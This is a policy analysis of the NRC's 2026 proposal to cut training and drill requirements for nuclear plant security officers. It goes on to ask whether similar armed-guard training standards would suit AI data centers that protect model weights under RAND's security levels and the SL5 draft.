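| 40 hours of on-the-job training (NRC) | The minimum amount | How to teach each topic |
| One tactical drill per quarter (NRC) | The frequency | The scenario and its difficulty |
| 80 percent on a written exam (NRC) | The pass mark | The questions |
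| One mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds (DOE) | The test and the result | How officers train for it |
| The skills needed to perform the duty (both) | The result, in general terms | Almost everything else, including how to measure it |

A standard can be precise about results without controlling the training. For the mile run, an officer can prepare however she likes as long as she finishes in time. A requirement that she have "the skills needed to perform the duty" is closer to what a site needs from its officers, but two inspectors could disagree about whether she meets it.

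Fixed requirements are easy to check, but they can waste time. For example, a former military police officer and a recent high school graduate must complete the same 40 hours of training. Performance-based standards work best when the result is easy to observe. A regulator can require a pump to deliver a certain flow and then measure it. But real attacks on nuclear sites are so rare that regulators have to judge guards by drills, exercises and test scores.

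### What the NRC proposed

The NRC published its proposal on June 26, 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, expects the final security rule on January 12, 2027, according to its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1. The alliance's dates are approximate. It expected the rule on reactor designs on November 4, but gHale reported on October 28 that that rule was final.

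The rule still appeared to be pending in early December. If the NRC publishes it on January 12 and keeps its proposed schedule, it will take effect on February 11, and plants will have to comply by July 11. Plants that comply with the current rule could keep their existing programs.

The proposal by NRC (2026) would make these changes at power plants:

| | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-job training for contingency duties | At least 40 hours | No set hours, but officers must show they can do the job |
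| Written exams | 80 percent to pass; yearly for armed officers | Not required |
| Tactical drills for each officer with a response role | Four a year | Two a year |
| Force-on-force exercises for each officer with a response role | One a year | One every three years |
| Range sessions | Every four months | No set interval |
| Day, night and tactical shooting tests | Yearly, with minimum scores | Yearly, with the same minimum scores |
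| Minimum age for armed officers | 21 | 18, or the state's minimum if higher |
| Qualification records | An instructor records and a supervisor attests | Either one can do both |
| Armed responders | At least ten | The plant sets its own minimum |

The proposal would also remove the lists of equipment that plants must provide. The NRC expects this change to make it easier for plants to adopt new technology.

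The proposed text of Appendix B keeps all three yearly shooting tests, although the NRC's explanation of the changes lists "required courses of fire" among the requirements it would remove. The proposed text would be the law, so the tests would stay. The range sessions between them would no longer have a fixed interval.

The NRC also writes that plants would have to train officers with weapons often enough to keep the officers shooting accurately, but Section VI, the part of Appendix B for power plants, would not state this requirement. It would require officers to have the skills for their duties and plants to describe their firearms training in their plans. Because the NRC would keep the three-month scheduling window for yearly tests, an officer could go 18 months without visiting a range unless the plant's plan required more frequent visits.

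The NRC would delete the numerical eyesight and hearing limits from Section VI, but a new introduction to Appendix B would require power plants to follow the same limits in Section I.

At fuel facilities, the NRC would drop the list of 100 areas of knowledge that companies must consider. But it would raise one fixed requirement, the minimum shotgun score. An officer can now pass the Section IV test with half her pellets on target, but she would instead need at least 70 percent on a recognized course. Category I facilities would have to hold no more than three security exercises a year, down from four.

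Many of the deleted training methods would remain as advice. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists DG-5093, a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.75, which covers training for power plant security staff. Plants would not have to follow the guide, so an inspector could cite a plant for departing from one of its methods only if the plant had committed to that method in its own plan.

#### How much less practice officers would get

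Over three years, an officer with a response role must currently take part in at least 12 drills and three force-on-force exercises. The proposal would lower the minimum to five drills and one exercise, with the exercise also counting as one of the two drills required that year.

The proposed text sets no maximum gap between an officer's exercises. If a plant counted exercises in fixed three-year periods, an officer could take part at the start of one period and not again until the end of the next, nearly six years later. An officer who left within three years might never take part.

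Each plant would have to run at least one full exercise a year, and an NRC evaluation could count as that year's exercise. One exercise a year might not cover everyone. For example, a plant that exercised its five shifts one at a time would need five exercises every three years, compared with 15 now.

The NRC presents these cuts as part of a move to performance-based standards, but the new rule would still require a fixed, though smaller, number of drills. A performance-based rule would tie the number of drills to how well officers did in them.

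#### What the changes would save

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for industry. That is a little under $1 million a year for each of about 55 power plant sites, if spread evenly. The training changes would account for only part of the savings, because the estimate also covers other subjects, such as drug testing.

Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the clear objective of the NRC's proposal is to let owners cut spending on security staff and programs. When NRC (2026) announced the proposal, Chairman Ho Nieh said it would eliminate unnecessary burden "without compromising security".

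Both could be right about the motive, since the executive order behind the proposal directed the NRC to reduce burdens. Whether the cuts would make guard forces worse depends on whether three of the NRC's claims are true: that training programs are mature, that performance data would show a decline, and that plants know their own training needs.

### Are training programs mature enough?

The NRC argues that plants' established programs have consistently kept officers skilled enough to respond to an attack. The 2025 results offer some support, since plants lost few NRC exercises and inspectors made no findings about training.

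But plants achieved these results with four drills and an exercise each year. The results suggest that this schedule is enough for most plants, but provide little evidence of how plants would perform with two drills a year and an exercise every three years.

A mature program can also have inexperienced officers. If a fifth of a plant's officers left each year, about half the force would have joined within the past three years. Those officers would have practiced far less under the proposed schedule than their predecessors had at the same stage.

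The claim of maturity is weakest for new reactors, which have no record. The NRC recognized this and asked commenters whether it should limit the cuts to plants with enough experience. As drafted, the cuts would apply to all plants. The NRC could easily fix this by starting new plants on the current schedule and letting them qualify for the lighter one.

A better argument for the cuts is that full exercises take a lot of staff time. If every officer has to complete one each year, a plant may run many easy exercises, and officers might learn more from fewer, harder ones. Less time on drills could also reduce overtime.

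The proposal does not require plants to use the time they save for better exercises, though, and some officers may already want more practice. In GAO's 2005 survey at DOE sites, many officers said they had few chances to practice tactics as a unit. The survey is old and those officers worked under different rules, but it is a good reason to ask power plant officers the same question before halving their drills.

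### Would performance data reveal a decline?

The NRC expects plants to use performance data to decide how often officers need weapons training. It also expects plants to use their evaluation programs to identify officers whose performance is declining, and their corrective action programs to fix the problems. But much of the data comes from drills and exercises, so cutting them would also make a plant less likely to notice a decline.

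Suppose an officer has developed a bad habit, such as forgetting to report her position over the radio, and any one drill or exercise has a 25 percent chance of revealing it:

| | Current schedule | Proposed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Drills and exercises in one year | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of noticing within one year | 76% | 44% |
| Drills and exercises in three years | 15 | 6 |
| Chance of noticing within three years | 99% | 82% |

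These figures are calculated as if each event were equally likely to reveal the problem. But a full exercise would probably reveal more than a small drill, and the proposal cuts full exercises most.

A weakness in the plant's plan would be easier to find because it could show up in any shift's drills. A plant that drilled five shifts separately would still hold about ten drills a year. If each drill had the same 25 percent chance of revealing the weakness, the plant would have a 94 percent chance of noticing it within a year. It would therefore mostly lose information about individual officers and teams.

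#### What shooting scores could show

Yearly shooting scores would remain, and they could be useful performance data. Suppose 100 officers each fire 60 shots and would hit 80 percent in the long run. Even if an officer's skill stayed the same, her score would fall by at least ten percentage points from one year to the next about 9 percent of the time. But chance would rarely move the average of all 100 officers by more than about 1.5 points. If that average fell by three points on the same course in similar conditions, the plant would have good reason to think its officers' shooting was getting worse.

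A plant could therefore lengthen the interval between range sessions and watch the average score. But the proposed Appendix B does not require the plant to calculate an average, report it to the NRC or return to more frequent practice if the average falls. A well-run plant would probably do this anyway, so the rule matters more for a badly run plant, which might record only that everyone had passed.

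Shooting scores also can't show whether a team still communicates well. For that, the plant would need drills.

#### Who would check the data

The NRC retired its separate training inspection along with the inspection that covered plants' protective strategies and their programs for evaluating officers' performance, according to Nuclear News. The NRC now expects those evaluation programs to detect a decline. Its new inspections keep the most important parts of both retired inspections, and the NRC has said that regional inspectors will still examine a sample of training.

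The proposal would also relax two of the plants' internal checks. Plants now have to review their security programs at least every 24 months, but under the proposal they would set the timing according to risk. The proposal would also let one person both record and attest to an officer's qualification, so the instructor who taught her could be the only person to sign. Requiring a second signature gives someone else a chance to ask questions, though it can't rule out false records like those at Oak Ridge.

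Lyman also objects that the NRC has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it formed after the September 2001 attacks. The NRC can still inspect plants without a separate office, but fewer of its managers may now focus mainly on security.

Together, these changes would make the NRC rely more on plants' own data while giving it fewer ways to check them, though each change might be reasonable alone.

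### Do plants know what training they need?

The NRC argues that training fits the difficulty of a task and an officer's experience better when the plant sets it than when a single federal number applies everywhere. This is plausible because an alarm station operator and an armed responder need different skills, and a week of training may be too long for one new hire and too short for another.

Plants can already exceed the 40-hour minimum, so removing it would only let them give some officers less training. Less training makes sense for an officer who has just moved from a similar plant, but it is risky for a beginner whose employer needs to fill a shift. The NRC could allow shorter training for experienced officers who pass a practical test and keep the minimum for everyone else.

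The case for dropping written exams is stronger. An officer can choose the right answer about deadly force on paper and still make a bad decision when someone is shouting at her. A realistic scenario would test her judgment better. But an exam is cheap, and every officer answers the same questions. If a plant replaced it with an informal conversation, an inspector would have little to check afterward.

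One reason to set minimum training requirements is that the plant's operator pays for the training. The operator may know exactly what its officers need and still decide that the last few hours aren't worth the cost, because an attack is very unlikely and the savings are certain.

The NRC would review these decisions before approving a new plant's security plans. If an existing plant changed its program, the NRC would check the change through inspections, so officers could train under the new program for some time before the NRC examined it.

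#### The number of armed responders

Every plant must currently have at least ten armed responders, whatever its size or layout. Under the proposal, each plant would decide how many it needs to defeat the design basis threat. This could suit a small reactor with strong barriers, but setting the number too low would be more serious than an error in a training schedule, because good training can only partly make up for having too few people.

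UCS argues that owners could get rid of their armed responders and rely solely on local police, who may arrive late and lack the training and resources to handle an attack. The proposal would allow this, but only with the Commission's prior approval. The NRC expects most plants able to use its new alternatives to be advanced designs with security built in.

#### The result that plants must achieve

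If plants are free to choose their methods, the result they must achieve matters more. Today they have to prevent sabotage of spent fuel and significant damage to the reactor core. The proposal would instead require them to prevent a release of radioactivity above dose limits set elsewhere in the NRC's rules.

Lyman objects that this would permit severe damage to a plant and a larger radioactive release than in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC replies that the new goal also fits reactors without a conventional core, and that existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage and fuel sabotage. But existing plants could also choose the new goal, and some might then need to protect less equipment. This would make the guard force's job easier, so it could meet the new standard with less training.

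The NRC would also replace "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance". The Commission decided in 2016 that the two were functionally equivalent. If so, the new wording should change little, but it could make it harder for an inspector to insist on more than a plant wants to do.

### The pandemic as a test of longer intervals

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the NRC let plants postpone or skip some training, which could have shown how quickly officers' skills fade. On April 15, 2020, the NRC gave its inspectors guidance on how to treat plants that moved training outside its normal interval. Five days later, it opened a fast process for temporary exemptions with a letter to the industry, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Planned Actions* (2020).

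NRC's *Power Reactor Training and Qualification for Personnel Performing Security Duties*, a web page about the exemptions, lists seven areas in which plants could ask for relief:

- on-the-job training
- medical examinations for yearly physical requalification
- tactical drills and the plant's own force-on-force exercises
- annual requalification
- range sessions
- certification of firearms instructors and armorers
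- twice-yearly test firing of weapons

The NRC expected plants to use the exemptions only for people who had already met the requirement, so a plant could not use one to put an untrained recruit on an armed post. It also expected plants to try to comply before applying, but it did not require them to have a confirmed case of COVID-19.

A plant that stopped its drills had to use at least one substitute. Officers could talk through an attack at a table, practice over the radio from their response positions, review lessons from an earlier exercise, or walk a route that attackers or defenders had used in an earlier exercise. These would help officers remember the plan, but they are a poor substitute for carrying it out against live opponents.

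The NRC expected plants to make up missed annual exercises, but not missed quarterly drills. The exemptions did not cover the NRC's own evaluations, which it conducts every three years.

#### How long the exemptions lasted

Each exemption had its own end date. The trade newsletter RadWaste Monitor reported the exemption for the spent fuel site at Trojan, a closed plant in Oregon. Officers there had to complete their yearly physical requalification by December 31, 2020, or within 90 days of the end of the federal health emergency, whichever came first. An officer who had last requalified in June 2019 could wait about 18 months, which was already the longest gap allowed between yearly tests at power plants.

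Other plants may have had relief for longer. In April 2020, Energy Harbor asked for exemptions from periodic requalification for its plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio. NRC's *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), published in January, again lists training exemptions for the company, including one for Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania.

The NRC had extended the fast process beyond the end of 2020. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updated Planned Actions*, Lubinski and Nieh (2020) told plants what they would need to submit, including information on the possible cumulative effects of exemptions. Nieh led the NRC's reactor office at the time and later, as chairman, announced the 2026 proposal. The health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, but individual exemptions could expire much earlier.

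#### Whether anyone measured the officers' skills

No public comparison of officers' skills before and after the exemptions appears to exist. The NRC's web page covers what plants should do during the gap and which exercises they should make up, but it doesn't mention testing how much officers had forgotten.

The NRC reviewed other lessons from the pandemic. *Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned* (Franke, 2022) recommends continuing to use communications technology and new approaches to make inspections more efficient. In another review, the NRC looked for ways to speed up licensing. These lessons are useful to an agency, but they can't show whether guards who missed several drills performed worse in the next one.

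In the January 2021 notice, the NRC reasoned that postponing emergency preparedness exercises would not harm a plant's response, because its emergency staff were already qualified and substitute measures would maintain their skills. The same reasoning would apply to guards. The NRC could have tested the prediction when normal training resumed.

Plants probably had the data needed for a comparison. Suppose an officer passed her shooting tests in June 2019, postponed the next ones until December 2020 and took them again in June 2021. Her scores might have dropped after the long gap and recovered later. But the NRC required plants to keep superseded requalification records for only three years, so her plant could have discarded her 2019 scores in December 2023 and her 2020 scores in June 2024, two years before the NRC published its proposal.

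The NRC's yearly counts of lost exercises are too small to reveal a trend and don't show which plants had exemptions.

Even a careful study would have had limits, because the officers had practiced on the full schedule for years before the pandemic and might have coped well with a temporary break but not with a permanent cut. The NRC doesn't cite the pandemic as evidence when explaining the proposed drill cuts, although it does so in support of new rules on working hours. The exemptions show that the NRC was willing to accept longer gaps in an emergency, but they provide no evidence that officers kept their skills.

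### Linking training to results

Only a random sample of officers has to take DOE's timed run each year, but if too many of them fail, the site has to test everyone until results improve.

The NRC could do something similar with drills. A plant might have to hold four a year until it had gone three years without a serious weakness in an exercise, and then only two. If its officers later lost an exercise or performed much worse on unannounced tests, the plant would go back to four. The plant would have more freedom while its officers did well, and could correct a decline without waiting for a new federal rule.

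If losing an exercise meant more drills, plant operators would want easier exercises. The NRC would therefore need to keep control over the scenarios and the mock attackers, which would conflict with its plan to leave exercises to the plants after 2028. It could reduce the problem by also using measures that are harder to manipulate, such as shooting scores on an unchanged course and the time officers take to reach their positions without warning.

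The agency could also collect the evidence it missed during the pandemic by letting a randomly chosen half of the plants adopt the lighter schedule first and comparing them with the others for two years. Plants lose too few exercises to make comparing losses useful, but average scores and response times could reveal a meaningful difference. By the NRC's estimate, delaying the whole proposal at half the plants for two years would cost about $45 million to $52 million in lost savings, and delaying only the training changes would cost less.

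## What a comparable standard for guards at AI facilities would involve

The NRC can debate how many drills an officer needs because nuclear power plants already have an official threat description, approved training plans and years of exercise results, none of which has a public equivalent for AI facilities.

Security planners worry most about an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Training a leading model is very expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's restrictions.

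### What existing proposals require

The security levels that planners now use come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024). Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The amount of guarding increases with the level:

| Level | Guarding at the data center |
|---|---|
| SL2 | Guards, with entry only for authorized people |
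| SL3 | At least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, and frequent sweeps for intruders |
| SL4 | Guards and digital systems on every access route at all times |
| SL5 | "Multiple armed guards" and digital systems at all times |

RAND does not appear to specify any training, shooting score or drill for the armed guards. This isn't surprising, since it offers its security levels as benchmarks rather than a complete standard. But a company could meet the SL5 benchmark for guards with people who had never practiced together.

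In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for the top level. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The most sensitive systems would sit in "Red Zones", rooms built to the construction standards for US intelligence facilities. An alarm there would require a response within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

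The draft does not appear to specify whether responders are armed or how they train. This may be because the first version focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and computer chips, and a company can train guards much faster than it can build a data center.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense law, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for AI systems that the department acquires. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that these standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. The section's training clause covers awareness of AI security and the development of AI security experts, not guards. Its mandate on physical security is broad enough for the department to add guard qualifications, but they would bind only companies with a relevant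 defense contract.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states.

A proposed amendment to the next year's defense bill would go a little further toward the nuclear model. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Defense Department review how DOE handles secret nuclear information and assess the value of a central, highly secure AI project, including its physical security. The amendment's "minimum qualification standards" are for AI specialists, not guards.

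None of these documents appears to set qualifications for armed guards. AI companies may have their own standards that they don't publish. RAND found in 2024 that the companies' voluntary safety frameworks did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. State licensing rules may also apply to armed guards at AI facilities, but states write them for guards in general.

#### Data centers on DOE land

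Some AI facilities could be built near guard forces that already meet nuclear standards. In *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* (2025), the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) invited companies to build at Idaho National Laboratory. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, DOE later issued solicitations for Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah. The NNSA issued the Savannah River solicitation.

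DOE's protective forces might not guard these data centers. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE seeks data center proposals for Idaho National Lab* (2025) reports that applicants would build, operate and decommission the Idaho projects. If a company also hired its own guards, DOE's Part 1046 might not cover them, because it applies to the department's contractor forces. Whether the rule applied would depend on the terms of each agreement and on who employed the guards.

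### Which nuclear requirements would carry over

| Nuclear element | At an AI facility |
|---|---|
| Threat description | Lacks a basis |
| Duty analysis | Carries over |
| Suitability | Needs changing |
| Shooting | Needs changing |
| Fitness | Needs changing |
| Drills | Needs changing |
| Outside evaluation | Lacks a basis |

#### Threat description

The NRC's design basis threat mainly describes attackers who arrive in person. Thiergart and colleagues describe an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and up to $1 billion. These figures suit a long espionage or hacking campaign. A site can't tell from them whether to expect two burglars or a trained assault team, so nobody can use them to set the target distances for an officer's weapons qualification.

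An AI threat description would also need an upper limit. The NRC does not expect private guards to defeat an enemy of the state, but foreign states are the main adversaries in the SL5 draft. A reasonable limit might include a small covert team working for a foreign government but exclude an open military attack, because better marksmanship would not be a sensible defense against one. RAND lists "military takeover" as a separate method of attack and gives the example of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted.

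The Defense Department could write a threat description for its contractors under section 1513. It would probably have to keep the details secret, as the NRC and DOE do, so some planners at each company would need security clearances.

#### Duties and suitability

The method of duty analysis can also be used at AI facilities, though it would produce a different list of tasks than at a power plant. The SL5 draft requires continuous escorts for most visitors and double sets of interlocking doors at every Red Zone entrance. RAND's benchmarks include regular searches for unauthorized devices. If guards did those searches, they would need to be able to recognize a suspicious cable, a skill that no nuclear shooting or fitness test measures.

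RAND recommends that, from SL4 upward, people with direct access to the weights come under a suitability program comparable to the military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Armed guards should face similar checks, since they know the site's defenses and can get close to what it protects.

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. The company must rescreen people at the highest level every 13 months. Only they may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present there at all times. The draft does not appear to make an exception for guards answering an alarm. A site would therefore have to clear its responders to the highest level, or write a rule for emergency entry and practice it.

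Private employers also have less information than the government. The task force lists as an open question whether companies can vet people well enough on their own.

#### Shooting and fitness

Safe weapon handling, tests in poor light and training on when to use deadly force would all be as useful at a data center as at a reactor, but the courses of fire would need redesigning. Inside a server hall, an officer might have to shoot along a narrow aisle with colleagues behind the attacker. In an outdoor electrical yard, the distances could be much longer. A site could follow the NRC's advice on tactical courses and build rough copies of both places at its range.

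The NRC's pass marks would be a convenient starting point for a standard for AI facilities, but the standard should treat them as provisional. No public evidence appears to link those scores to success in defending a nuclear plant, let alone a data center.

On fitness, the NRC's current rule is a better model than DOE's fixed running times because it requires the test to simulate conditions at the site. The 5-minute alarm response in the SL5 draft supplies a time limit for such a test. If an officer needs 30 seconds to understand the alarm and collect her equipment, and another minute to get through the interlocking doors, she has three and a half minutes left for the route. At DOE's slowest passing pace for the half-mile run, she could cover about 660 yards. That would be plenty in a compact building, where DOE's run might exclude capable officers unnecessarily, but it might not be enough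 on a large campus, especially in body armor.

#### Drills and outside evaluation

Team drills would carry over to AI facilities more easily than force-on-force exercises, because officers can practice communicating and moving as a team without a detailed threat description. Force-on-force exercises are full mock attacks, so planners need that description to decide how many attackers to send and what they can do.

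Guards at a power plant coordinate with reactor operators, but drills at an AI facility would need to include the network security staff, who might have to disconnect systems or lock encryption keys while the guards respond. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices in Red Zones and requires shielding that blocks radio signals, so officers would have to train on wired equipment, or the site would need an approved alternative. Laser equipment for mock battles might also need approval.

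Outside evaluation is harder to copy. RAND recommends that skilled outside teams test physical security, but they would mainly test whether an intruder can get in, and the company would choose and pay them. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. The task force asks whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

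The mock attacks at Y-12 were compromised even though they took place under federal oversight. An AI company that planned, ran and graded its own exercises would have fewer protections against the same problem.

The department's existing cybersecurity certification program may offer a partial solution for defense contractors. Under Section 1513, the department must build on that program where feasible, and RAND notes that the program's top level requires a compliance assessment. The department could add guard training to that assessment, although cybersecurity assessors would need help from people who know how to evaluate an armed force.

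### Three test cases

#### An armed raid to take storage hardware

An armed raid is the threat most like nuclear theft, and the one against which training would help most. RAND cites a break-in at a Chicago data facility where attackers incapacitated a guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years.

The example is evidence that robbers will attack data centers, but the value of the haul suggests ordinary theft rather than an attempt to steal an AI model. The example also suggests that shooting skill may not be the main weakness. If a lone guard is surprised, a colleague who notices her silence and raises the alarm may help more than a higher score on her rifle test.

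Unlike plutonium, model weights can be encrypted, so thieves who take the hardware may get nothing useful unless they also obtain the keys. This difference affects what guards should train for. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights from security level 2 (SL2) upward. Weights in active use can be more exposed, so the site still needs physical protection.

The other difference is that weights can be copied. Recovering stolen plutonium takes it away from the thieves, but recovering a stolen drive doesn't contain the weights if someone has already unlocked and copied it. A connection running at 10 gigabits per second can transfer a terabyte in about 13 minutes. DOE's special response teams train to pursue and recover stolen material, but at an AI facility most of that effort would be better spent on keeping attackers away from the hardware.

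If barriers delay attackers for three minutes and officers take five to respond, the attackers could be gone before a qualified officer fires a shot. In that case, the site would gain more from strengthening the doors or moving the guard post than from raising the passing score for weapons qualification.

#### Sabotage of power or cooling

An attack on a data center's power or cooling resembles sabotage of a reactor, and the NRC's idea of a target set would transfer well. If a data center needs three of its four cooling units, any two units form a target set because the facility can tolerate losing only one. Officers who knew this would know to protect at least three.

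The likely consequences are quite different, though. A reactor that loses cooling can release radioactivity, while a data center would normally have to shut down. A shutdown could interrupt important services and cost a lot of money, but it would not usually endanger people living nearby. Armed force is harder to justify for preventing an outage than for preventing a radioactive release, and training on deadly force would have to reflect that.

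Guards also can't protect equipment outside the fence, which may include a substation or power line owned by a utility. Spare equipment, backup power or a second data center would help against attacks at any of these points, as well as against storms and ordinary breakdowns.

Planners have given sabotage less attention than theft. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft or copying of weights. The SL5 draft includes availability among its goals, but a facility's required construction standards depend on whether its owner is also worried about sabotage. The draft has not yet settled how to isolate shared power and cooling between Red Zones. A site's operator would have to decide that before telling officers which equipment to defend.

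#### Copying weights over a network

An attacker could copy the model weights through a network connection even if every guard were fit, alert and at her post with a perfect rifle score.

Technical limits address this much more directly. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit all data leaving the protected system to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. Copying the full set would then take 20 years. RAND warns that a smaller or compressed portion could still be useful, and recommends a large safety margin. An attacker who needed only a tenth of the data would take two years, which still gives the company a reasonable chance to notice.

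Guards can stop an unauthorized person from reaching a machine or bringing in a device that would bypass the limit. This work involves access control and searches, which require patience and attention more than marksmanship.

Some valuable information can leak without passing over a network. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the loss of techniques and design knowledge, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation or learn by seeing a screen. Armed guards can do little to stop an engineer from revealing such information in conversation outside work.

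### An illustration with 60 officers

A hypothetical AI facility with 60 armed officers, each with a response role and two weapons, illustrates how much activity the nuclear rules would create. No rule requires an AI facility to do any of this, and the number 60 is arbitrary.

| Attendances per year | NRC rules in force | NRC proposal of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical drills | 240 | 120 |
| Force-on-force exercises | 60 | About 20 |
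| Range sessions | About 180 | No set number |
| Qualification shoots | 360 | 360 |

Each of the 60 officers attends four drills, which makes 240 attendances. Each officer also shoots the day, night and tactical courses with each of two weapons, which makes 360 shoots. If the site combined both weapons in one tactical course, as the NRC's guide recommends, there would be 300 shoots. Retests would add to the total.

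Because an exercise could also count as a drill under the proposal, total attendance at drills and exercises could fall from 300 to 120.

The annual training time for each officer is modest. Assuming that a drill or range session takes four hours, an exercise eight and a qualification shoot one, the current rules would take about 42 hours per officer per year, or roughly one working week. The proposal would take between 15 and 27 hours, depending on whether the site kept its range sessions. These estimates exclude the time of instructors, controllers and mock attackers, as well as initial training. Under the current rules, 60 new officers with response duties would need at least 2,400 hours of on-the-job training in total.

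### The case for a standard

The simplest argument for a training standard is that SL5 already calls for armed guards. A company that tries to meet SL5 will put people with guns near its staff, and they should know how to handle the guns, when not to shoot and how to work as a team. This argument holds even if a raid is unlikely, because an untrained armed guard is dangerous even when nobody attacks.

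A written standard would also let customers, insurers and the government check a company's guards against it. At present, two companies could both truthfully report having armed guards even if one force drills every month and the other has never drilled.

Starting work on a standard early would leave time to fix mistakes. The NRC had to raise guard standards by emergency order after the September 2001 attacks. The AI industry might face a similar rush if models suddenly became more important to national security. RAND suggests that foreign military attacks on the models could then become possible. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources.

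### The case against

Without an agreed threat description, a detailed standard could give false confidence. The NRC's shooting courses and drill schedule would be easy to copy, but copying them would not show that officers who met them would stop the attackers an AI facility is likely to face. A company might then advertise "nuclear-grade" guards based on requirements designed for a different type of facility and different attackers.

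No federal agency appears to approve guard training plans or run mock attacks at private AI facilities the way the NRC does at nuclear power plants. A voluntary standard could still help companies that want good guards, but it would do little to stop others from getting certified as cheaply as possible.

More armed staff would mean more chances for accidents. In the 60-officer illustration, officers would handle live ammunition on up to 540 occasions a year in range sessions and qualification shoots alone, and would also carry loaded weapons on every shift. An accidental shot closed one DOE site's range. A company should compare this risk with a realistic estimate of how often armed guards would prevent a serious loss. For many data centers, the comparison may favor unarmed guards and a fast police response.

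That is a strong argument against arming guards unnecessarily, but not against training those who are armed. Standards that require training in safe handling should make accidents less likely for a force of a given size. However, a company might treat a standard as a reason to arm guards it would otherwise have left unarmed.

For most companies, the strongest argument against such a standard is that the money would be better spent on other security. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and only two of them, armed break-in and military takeover, are defined by the use of armed force. Limiting the data that can leave the system, improving encryption and checking insiders more closely would protect against many of the others. In section 1513, Congress also requires the Defense Department to weigh the benefits of new security rules against any slowing of AI development.

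RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack cannot make up for weak protection against another, so a site that needs SL5 would need both good guards and good network security. But RAND also generally recommends getting the controls at one level working well before paying for the next, and armed guards first appear in its benchmarks at SL5. A company still struggling to reach SL3 would therefore do better to spend its money on other controls than on rifle training.

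### What a site could adopt now

A facility that already has armed guards can act before there is a national standard. It could list each officer's duties, screen her thoroughly, test her weapon handling and judgment, and time her response to a real alarm point. It could also run short team drills that include the network security staff, and keep attendance records that an outside auditor could check against payroll and door records.

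National pass marks and full force-on-force exercises should wait until the government has described the threat and someone independent of the company can run the tests.
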